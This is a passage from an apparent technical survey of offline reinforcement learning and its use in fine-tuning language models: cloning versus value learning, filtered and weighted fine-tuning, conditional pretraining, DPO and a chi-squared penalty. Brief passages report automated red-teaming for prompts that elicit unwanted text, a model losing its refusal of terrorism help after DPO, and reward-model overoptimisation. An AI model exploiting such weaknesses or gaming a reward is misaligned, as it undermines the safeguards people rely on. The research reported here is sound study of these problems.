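Most benchmarks test a policy in the environment that produced the data. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) instead tested policies on unseen levels of Procgen, a set of simple video games, and on unseen shopping instructions for a simulated website. Offline methods did worse than online ones in the new environments. An earlier version, *A Study of Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reports that cloning typically did better than both offline reinforcement learning and sequence models such as Decision Transformer.

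One possible explanation is that pessimism makes a policy too cautious in unfamiliar surroundings. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether it is applied evenly. In their experiment, a two-jointed arm has to reach a central target. The policy is trained with the shoulder at four positions around a circle and tested at all the others. The correct movement is the same at every position, apart from a rotation.

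If pessimism lowers the values equally in all four positions, a network can still learn that rotation makes no difference. If one position has fewer records, pessimism lowers its values more, and the network may learn a difference that isn't real. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that a network can generalise perfectly when pessimism is extreme but uniform, and fail when it is mild but uneven. The proof assumes a very wide network whose values already lead to the best actions in training.

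In experiments, lowering values evenly still gave nearly optimal results when the pessimism was ten times the largest possible return. Uneven pessimism did more harm as it increased. Training the policy to act consistently across rotated copies of each state helped both IQL and CQL, and worked better than adding the rotated copies to the dataset. This requires knowing the symmetry in advance, which is harder for a shopping website than for a robot arm.

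### Newer benchmarks

The scores from 2021 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, because newer benchmarks use harder tasks and stronger methods. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 85 datasets in which the learner receives a goal state instead of a reward and has to reach it from wherever it starts. The paper gives each method a similar amount of tuning and runs most tests with eight seeds.

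The table compares goal-conditioned versions of cloning and IQL with CRL and HIQL. CRL estimates the recorded policy's values without bootstrapping and improves the policy once. HIQL chooses an intermediate goal, then an action towards it.

| Task and data | Cloning | IQL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, long routes | 24 | 34 | 83 | 91 |
| Large maze, short pieces of routes | 3 | 7 | 11 | 67 |
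| Maze with random teleporters | 26 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Dribbling a ball, separate skills | 24 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Pressing buttons to solve a puzzle | 2 | 95 | 3 | 12 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of stitching trajectories together. In the second row, no recorded trajectory spans more than four cells of the maze, so a policy has to join several. HIQL kept much of its success there, but CRL lost most of its because a single round of improvement gives little credit to joining trajectories.

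The third row isolates the effect of luck. The maze is the same size as in the first row, but a teleporter sends the robot to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. HIQL's success fell by more than half, while cloning scored about the same as in the first row. HIQL's score fell because it tends to treat lucky outcomes as ones it can reliably achieve.

Cloning performed best in the ball task, where some recordings show walking without the ball and others show dribbling. So even when a task requires stitching, a value-based method may not succeed at it.

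### Long tasks and very large datasets

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* compares CQL, a value-learning method, with cloning and Decision Transformer, and finds the latter two preferable as tasks get longer. The bounds above suggest that long tasks should favour value learning, since each extra step gives a clone another chance to err. But those bounds assume a table of values. When a neural network estimates the values, its errors can build up each time the Bellman update passes them back a step.

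Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with a simulated combination lock. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it uses another estimate. For a lock with 4,096 positions, this reduces the number of estimates in the chain from about 4,096 to 64. Both versions fitted their training targets about equally well, but ordinary Q-learning's estimates were much further from the true values. Its performance also fell faster as the lock grew longer, and larger networks and slower training helped little.

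They then trained standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. They made the four robot tasks easier to learn by supplying exact positions instead of images and by checking that the data covered what was needed. None of the methods (cloning, IQL, CRL and a policy-constraint method) solved all four tasks, and all failed completely when the robot had to arrange eight cubes. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, didn't solve the problem.

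Earlier work was more encouraging. In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that performance on a collection of Atari games improved as the network grew. They tested whether the method could handle more tasks, whereas the billion-step experiments tested harder and longer ones.

Shortening the chain of estimates helped on several of the long tasks. On the eight-cube task, the gain came instead from splitting the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal and another that acts towards it. This split helped even when both parts were trained by plain copying. SHARSA, the method Park and colleagues propose, combines the two ideas. It trains both parts of the policy by copying, samples several subgoals and uses a value function to choose the best. Counting a close variant, it was the only approach with more than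 negligible success on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four.

Results from September 2026 show how large the effect can be. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* gives success rates for a simulated humanoid in a giant maze, again with a billion recorded steps:

| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Cloning with a flow-based policy | 0 |
| IQL | 3 |
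| Policy constraint (SAC with a cloning term) | 5 |
| One-step Bellman targets | 3 |
| Multi-step Bellman targets | 78 |
| SHARSA | 42 |
| DCRL | 93 |

DCRL is one of a group of methods that use the triangle inequality, the rule that the shortest route from A to C is no longer than the shortest routes from A to B and B to C combined. With enough data, some forms of value learning can succeed on very long tasks where cloning fails completely, but the standard forms fail on those tasks too.

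A drawback of multi-step targets is that they include whatever the recorded policy did during those steps. SHARSA, for example, assumes that short stretches of the data are close to optimal. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data and no randomness.

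### Conditions that favour each choice

Copying is better supported than offline reinforcement learning when the data come from experts, the policy will start where the experts started, and the demonstrations already show the whole task. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), which trains one policy for robots with different bodies, cloning and IQL both scored about 63 on expert data for walking forwards. In November 2026, *MAC-v2* still described cloning as a strong baseline that offline reinforcement learning struggles to improve on when robot demonstrations are nearly expert. The case for copying is even stronger when the demonstrations are few and come from humans, or when nobody can tune a value-based method properly.

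The evidence favours value learning over cloning when the data mix good and bad behaviour and cover the useful alternatives. In the study of different robot bodies, IQL scored 51.9 on mixed data for walking backwards, compared with 42.9 for cloning. The evidence also favours value learning when starting positions vary or tasks require stitching. For very long tasks, this holds only if the method limits the build-up of value errors, for instance with multi-step targets or subgoals. If the policy must work in new environments, the evidence favours cloning unless the training data or method supplies the regularities that those environments share.

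*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, recommends trying cloning first in any offline study. If a more elaborate method cannot beat cloning, the data may contain too little information for improvement, or the value estimates may be overfitted. Kumar and colleagues' experiments suggest that the value network may also be using too little of its capacity. In the medium maze, the regulariser meant to correct this raised CQL's result from 20.8 to 55.9 per cent on the same data.

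## How does the choice carry over to fine-tuning language models?

A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given a prompt and the text so far. Most of the methods above therefore have a counterpart in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to particular tasks.

| Offline reinforcement learning | Language models |
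|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | The next token, or a whole answer |
| Behaviour cloning | Supervised fine-tuning on recorded answers |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | Rejection sampling: keep the answers that score well and fine-tune on those |
| Policy constraint | A KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy |

If the action is a whole answer, each prompt is a one-step problem like the 100-record example. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that supervised fine-tuning, like behaviour cloning, depends on good demonstrations and suffers from compounding errors.

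The standard objective for training a language model with rewards is the one already described, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from a reference policy $\pi_0$. Here $\pi_0$ is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early example, trained a reward model on people's choices among four answers, then trained a language model to increase the reward model's scores with a penalty of this kind. BRAC's penalty has the same form, but its reference is the policy that produced the data. In language-model training, people or a different model may have written the recorded answers, in which case staying close to $\pi_0$ does not keep the model close to the dataset.

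### What is different about text

Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so transitions are deterministic. Lucky transitions therefore can't mislead return conditioning and trajectory weighting, unless the model also uses a search engine or talks to other agents. A response can still score well by luck, because faulty reasoning sometimes ends in the right answer.

A hospital can only estimate its doctors' behaviour policy, but when a language model has generated its own training answers, the training program can calculate the exact probability that the model would produce each one. It cannot do this for answers written by people or by a model whose weights are secret.

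Pretraining gives a language model a much better starting policy than a robot usually has. Even on hard problems, some of the model's attempts may be correct, so filtering by reward can still leave examples to train on.

Many tasks give a single score at the end, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Every token in the answer then has the same return, so filtering by return trains the model on the mistakes in a successful answer along with the good steps. A Q-function could in principle distinguish them, but *Q-SFT* describes value-based offline methods as particularly hard to scale to large language models for multi-turn tasks.

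Rewards can still help without such a filter. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared several offline methods with teacher forcing, the usual method of training a model to predict each recorded next token. Offline reinforcement learning clearly performed better. Teacher forcing trains the model to match only the recorded wording, although another reply may mean the same thing.

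### Filtered fine-tuning

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used filtering to teach a model to reason in steps. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples, then had it write out reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the attempts with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the new model to generate the next set of attempts.

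The model scored 72.5 per cent on a multiple-choice test of common sense, close to the 73.0 per cent of a model 30 times larger and 12.5 points above a model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning.

The procedure stalls when the model stops solving new questions, because failed attempts contribute nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each unsolved question, asked it for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed. This brought harder questions into the dataset. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in preliminary tests, such hints also produced many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

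*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023) applied a similar loop to machine translation. In each round, the model generates a dataset and then trains on it in several passes, using only the outputs that score above a threshold that rises with each pass. Human raters judged the translations better than those of a supervised baseline.

Singh and colleagues simplified the method into ReST-EM, for mathematics and programming problems where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. In each round, ReST-EM samples many answers per problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. With Google's PaLM 2 models, this gave larger gains than fine-tuning on solutions written by people. Most of the improvement came in the first couple of rounds, and Singh and colleagues suspect that further rounds overfitted the small set of training problems. They retrained from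 the base model each round instead of continuing from the latest version. Scores on the training task were similar either way, but retraining from the base model gave much better results on related tasks.

Filtering a model's own answers implicitly constrains the policy. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. A policy that reproduces only its correct answers, in their original proportions, has a reverse KL of $\log(1/p)$ from the original model. That is 0.7 nats for a question the model gets right half the time and 4.6 nats for one it gets right 1 per cent of the time. The optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective converges to this same policy as $\beta$ approaches zero.

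The filter's weakness is that it keeps lucky guesses. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 30 per cent of its attempts at a question with five options, and guesses at random in the rest. Out of 100 attempts, 30 pass the filter through correct reasoning and 14 pass by luck, so lucky guesses make up about 32 per cent of the answers kept.

Filtered fine-tuning remains in use. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as common in post-training and adapts it to reduce the effect of luck. The adapted method looks for sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably lead to good rewards, then trains on the best recorded example of such a sequence. Jiang and colleagues' survey lists fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers among current ways to teach reasoning.

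### Fine-tuning on curated data as a lower bound

Filtered fine-tuning looks like plain imitation, but Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that it also optimises an approximation to the expected reward. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the policy that produced the answers and $R(y)$ the reward for an answer $y$. The expected reward of a new policy $\pi$ is

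$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

The ratio corrects for the fact that the answers came from a different policy, provided that $\pi$ stays within its support. For any positive number $z$, $z \ge 1 + \log z$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

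Only $\log \pi(y)$ depends on the new policy. If $R$ is 1 for answers that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, maximising the right-hand side means maximising the log-probability of the answers that passed, which is supervised fine-tuning on the filtered data.

The two sides are equal when $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the gap widens as the model moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $1+\log z$ is 1.69 when the ratio $z$ is 2, and only 3.30 when it is 10.

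Qin and Springenberg illustrate the effect of filtering for success with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 on half of its pulls, the right lever gives the same reward every time, and the policy that produced the data pulls each equally often. If only the successful pulls are kept, two-thirds of them are of the right lever.

| Chance of pulling the right lever | True average reward | Lower bound |
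|---|---|---|
| 50% (recorded policy) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 67% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | minus infinity |

The bound is highest at 67 per cent, so fine-tuning stops there, even though always pulling the right lever would be better.

### Importance weighting

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with a method they call importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT). It weights each answer that passed the filter by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model being trained. The bound becomes exact as $q$ approaches the current policy.

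In the lever example, the first round of fitting gives odds of two to one in favour of the right lever. If the program then sets $q$ to the new policy and fits again, the odds become four to one, and another round makes them eight to one. After ten rounds, the policy pulls the right lever 99.9 per cent of the time. With unlimited data, collecting and filtering fresh samples in every round would produce the same sequence of odds, but iw-SFT uses only the original records.

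Importance weighting also solves the earlier problem in which a good action won 90 of 100 times and a bad one won 90 of 900 times. Filtering leaves equal numbers of each, so the first fit chooses them equally often. The weights are then $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for the good action and $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ for the bad one, and the second fit chooses the good action 90 per cent of the time. This requires knowing how often the recorded policy took each action. Wrongly assuming equal frequencies would leave both weights at 1, and the policy would not improve.

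Weights for long answers can become extreme. If every token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 1 per cent more probable, the answer's weight rises to about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip or smooth the weights, which keeps $q$ closer to the recorded policy but loosens the bound.

For their main test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning examples. They attribute these examples to Google's Gemini Flash. They could not calculate that model's probabilities, so they used the starting model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

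| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | iw-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.6 | 64.1 |

The largest gain is three of AIME's 30 questions, which is weak evidence by itself. The theoretical correction was also only approximate because it used a substitute reference model.

Qin and Springenberg also tested the idea on walking robots, using the top 10 per cent of trajectories from three mixed D4RL datasets. Plain fine-tuning averaged 57.6. Sampling the best of those trajectories more often raised the average to 63.5, and adding importance weights raised it to 67.2, still below CQL's 72.6. On expert data, the weights made almost no difference.

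### Anchored fine-tuning

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) changes the weights in another way, by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for it. This cancels the factor of $1/\pi$ that arises in supervised fine-tuning because the gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. For a recorded token with a probability of 0.01, that factor is 100. DFT therefore favours recorded tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, whether or not they led to more reward.

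*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that DFT also optimises a lower bound on expected reward, and that this bound is tighter than ordinary fine-tuning's whenever the model gives the recorded answers unequal probabilities. But DFT creates a feedback loop in which training makes the likely answers more likely, which increases their weights. The model then concentrates on a shrinking part of the data and drifts from its starting point.

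Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty against this drift:

$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = L_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0,\pi)$$

This is forward KL with the original model in place of the data, so it penalises the new model for dropping text the original would have generated. In the medical tests, it worked better than reverse KL. The table gives average accuracy for two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 on medical questions and Qwen2.5 on mathematics.

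| Training | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

Adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning did not help, so the gain came from combining it with the new weights. DFT produced most of the gain in mathematics, where the model already had relevant skills. On the smaller medical dataset, DFT made the model worse than before training, and the penalty prevented this. Zhu and colleagues report an even lower score of 26.0 for DFT in another comparison on the same medical task.

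ASFT's advantage varied between experiments. DFT scored slightly higher than ASFT with 30,000 mathematics examples, and on programming tasks ASFT scored 27.0 against 26.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. In the medical comparison, DAPO, an online reinforcement-learning method, scored 42.3, barely more than ASFT, but took 21.6 hours compared with ASFT's 0.65. ASFT needs more than twice the memory of ordinary fine-tuning because it keeps a copy of the original model. A version that trains only a small set of added weights avoids most of this extra memory use.

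PriFT, a method by Wang, Li and colleagues, computes the weights with the frozen pretrained model instead of the model being trained. This consistently improved several weighting rules. The result suggests that instability comes partly from weights that change with the model.

### Filtering, weighting and conditioning during pretraining

The methods so far mostly start with a model that has already learned to imitate all kinds of text, good and bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, asked whether scores should guide pretraining from the beginning. They compared plain pretraining with five alternatives, which differ mainly in how they treat low-scoring text:

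| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Plain pretraining | Imitates it like any other text |
| Filtering | Discards documents with a low average score |
| Reward weighting | Imitates it with a smaller exponential weight |
| Advantage weighting | Does the same after subtracting a predicted score |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of its tokens |
| Conditional training | Imitates it after a marker meaning "bad" |

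Conditional training is the language-model counterpart of Decision Transformer. A program scores each sentence or line of code in the training data and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. When the trained model is used, its text starts with the "good" marker.

Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as names and email addresses, and following the standard style guide for Python code. Each task had an automatic scorer. The researchers tuned each method's settings separately for each task.

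They measured unwanted content by scoring 4,096 samples from each model with the same tool that had provided the training scores. To measure general ability, they estimated the forward KL divergence to each model from GPT-3, a much more capable model, or from Codex for the code task. A lower divergence suggests greater ability, but this measure favours plain pretraining because GPT-3 was trained that way too, so they also ran standard language and programming tests.

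Conditional training offered the best overall compromise. It reduced the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and no other method beat it on both unwanted content and divergence on any task. Filtering also removed much of the unwanted content, and removed the most on the code task, but it caused the largest loss of general ability on two of the three tasks. Reward weighting and advantage weighting reduced unwanted content only slightly but lowered general ability significantly. Unlikelihood worked well against offensive text but had little effect on the other two tasks.

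Weighting may have done poorly because it still trains the model to imitate bad text, only less strongly. Conditional training also trains the model to imitate bad text, but the marker lets the model learn from that text without producing it by default. Advantage labels also did better than weighting in the robot experiments. Luck is less of a problem here than in a gambling task because each score depends on the text itself, though a faulty scorer can still mislabel it.

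On language tests, the conditional model roughly matched plain pretraining. But for the code task, every method that used scores did worse than plain pretraining on tests of whether programs worked, except that filtering matched it when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better there than filtering or either form of weighting.

Korbak and colleagues also used another language model to search for prompts that would make the models produce unwanted text, in ten rounds of increasingly effective attacks. Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust. Unlikelihood was the most robust against offensive text but the least robust at protecting personal information. Every model produced more unwanted content as the attacks continued, with no sign of levelling off.

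Using the scores only late in training worked less well. The researchers took plain models trained on half or 90 per cent of the data and fine-tuned them with scores on the rest. For personal information, conditional training gave a result of 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when used for the last half and 0.0023 when used for the last tenth (lower is better). It took ten rounds of attacks to make the model trained with scores from the start leak as much as a fine-tuned one did after one.

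The comparison with filtering is somewhat uneven, because filtering accepts or rejects whole documents, whereas conditional training labels individual sentences, so one offensive sentence in a long document need not affect the rest. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which contains a later version of the study, acknowledges this mismatch. Korbak and colleagues had found that labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling documents, so some of conditional training's advantage may come from the finer labels. The models were also very small by current standards. Korbak and colleagues report that the developers of PaLM 2, a larger model, obtained good results on offensive text with markers on only a fraction of the pretraining data.

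## Is the usual KL penalty cautious enough for learning from fixed preference data?

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score an answer or write a good one. Preference data therefore consist of prompts with two answers each, one marked preferred and the other rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the two-stage method from the previous section, developers train a reward model on these choices and then use it to train the language model. The language model keeps writing new answers during the second stage, so RLHF is not purely offline.

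*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model on the recorded pairs alone. This makes preference training an offline problem, so the concern about untried actions applies to it too.

### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose. If $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, the probability that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

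$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 1 means people choose the better answer 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 raises this to 88 per cent.

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective is again the reference policy multiplied by exponential weights, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

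$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Nobody can calculate $Z$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi$ in training gives a loss for each pair of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

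$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

DPO's gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, and was much simpler to run.

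### How unseen answers gain probability

The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio between the two recorded answers changes. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.40 each, which leaves 0.20 for an answer that isn't in the data. Here are two possible results of training:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
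| First result | 0.76 | 0.038 | 0.202 |
| Second result | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

In both results the preferred answer is 20 times as probable as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the second, the preferred answer has lost half its probability and the model now usually gives the unseen answer. The reverse KL from the reference is 0.40 nats for the first result and 0.91 for the second. DPO never measures this KL, because that would require samples from the model being trained.

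The second result is an example of likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely even though its probability rises relative to that of the rejected answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". It also describes a small Gemma model that initially refused a request for help with terrorism, but complied after DPO moved probability away from its refusals. Displacement seems to be worst when the two answers in a pair are very similar. In work by Razin and colleagues that the paper cites, removing such pairs helped more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

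Unseen answers can also gain probability because the model generalises wrongly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) construct an example in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* with one prompt, four answers and $n$ recorded pairs. With $n = 100$, the reference policy gives an ordinary answer, with reward 0.5, half of the time. It gives each of two rare answers 0.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise an answer with reward 0. One rare answer has reward 1 and the other 0, but the model can learn which only from the data.

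There is about a 13 per cent chance that neither rare answer appears in any of the 100 pairs. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. If it does, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the unseen, worthless rare answer 60 per cent of the time. The ordinary answer drops from 50 to 40 per cent, although people usually prefer it to the only alternative in the data. The average reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255.

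### What happens with longer or looser training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a related problem in RLHF called overoptimisation, where optimising an imperfect reward model too far can lower the true score. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model on its labels. They could then track the true score, given by the fixed model, while a language model optimised the second model's score.

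DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference. With loose constraints, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing.

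The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The choice of loss mattered too. DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so there is no gap at which training would stop. IPO, a variant, uses a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed gap. Models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference at the same $\beta$, and the largest showed little or no overoptimisation.

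A developer would struggle to tell from the preference data alone when to stop training. In these experiments, DPO's loss and its accuracy at ranking pairs both had little relation to the quality of the summaries.

The probability of the preferred answers also fell during training, which sounds alarming for a method meant to favour them. Rafailov and colleagues show why some fall is unavoidable. Developers usually fine-tune $\pi_0$ on the preferred answers before they start DPO, so those answers resemble samples from $\pi_0$. The average change in their log-probability is then roughly

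$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0, \pi)$$

This average is the negative of the forward KL, so it can't be positive, and any move away from the reference lowers it. In the experiments, win rates first improved as the average fell and only later declined. A falling probability therefore doesn't prove damage. Whether there is damage depends on which answers gain the probability that the preferred ones lose.

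### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that reverse KL penalizes large changes in probability too little. Let $\rho = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. Reverse KL is the average of $\log\rho$ over the policy's own answers, so raising an answer's ratio from 10 to 100 adds only 2.3 to its penalty.

Errors in the estimated reward can grow much faster than that. If the root-mean-square error is $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's answers, the average error on a new policy's answers satisfies

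$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\rho]}$$

A policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of 1 in 25 could face an error of $5\varepsilon$. For an answer with a probability of 1 in 2,500, the possible error is $50\varepsilon$, ten times as large, while the reverse KL rises only from 3.2 to 7.8. (Huang and colleagues prove a version for differences between rewards, since preferences reveal nothing else.)

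The average ratio $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho]$ is, apart from constants, the chi-squared divergence, which is also the form of the penalty implicit in CQL. Huang and colleagues add it to the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0) - \beta\,\chi^2(\pi,\pi_0), \qquad \chi^2(\pi,\pi_0) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(\rho-1)^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation for the best ratio. Under KL alone it is $\log\rho = r/\beta + c$, where $c$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. With the extra penalty it becomes

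$$\log\rho + \rho = \frac{r}{\beta} + c$$

The constant $c$ differs between the two cases, but comparing them at the same right-hand side shows how differently they treat high rewards:

| Right-hand side | Ratio under KL alone | Ratio with chi-squared added |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.9 |

The KL penalty alone and the KL penalty with chi-squared added make bad answers less likely almost equally. For good answers, the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's grows exponentially with the scaled reward under KL alone, but roughly in proportion to it when chi-squared is added.

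The resulting method, χPO, replaces $\log\rho$ with $\log\rho + \rho$ in the DPO loss and clips extreme differences. It keeps the KL term, though a very small one would be enough, because the chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to zero, which would break the step that expresses rewards in terms of the policy.

In the four-answer example, suppose again that the learner has picked the wrong rare answer:

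| Training | Ordinary answer | Worthless rare answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50% | 0.5% | 0.255 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 62% | 1% | 0.31 |
| χPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

χPO has the stronger penalty at any given $\beta$, but DPO can't catch up by using a larger $\beta$, because no value takes it above about 0.42 here. A weak KL penalty lets the model give the worthless answer, and a strong one stops it from moving to the ordinary answer. In the 2025 conference version, Huang and colleagues give the long-run rates for examples of this kind. With the best $\beta$ for each method, χPO's shortfall from always giving the ordinary answer shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. DPO's shrinks only as $1/\log n$, so halving DPO's shortfall at 100 pairs would take 10,000 pairs.

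### The guarantee and the experiments

For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, a suitable $\beta$ keeps χPO's shortfall in reward within the order of

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the model class. $C$ is an average version of the coverage ratio $C^*$. It is 2 for a policy that always gives the ordinary answer and 200 for one that always gives the good rare answer, so 100 pairs may be enough to compete with the first policy but not the second. DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if a good policy is well covered.

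The theorem assumes that the recorded answers come from $\pi_0$, that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that the model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty. $R$ is the highest possible reward, and $V$ limits how far apart the rewards implied by the policy can be. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 when $R$ is 1 but about 22,000 when $R$ is 5, and Huang and colleagues say it is unavoidable under Bradley–Terry. They also say it is unclear how to choose the best $\beta$ from the data. Finally, they prove that if preferences can be circular (A preferred to B, B to C and C to A), no algorithm can rely on good coverage of the target policy alone.

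Their experiment used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation task. The table gives win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
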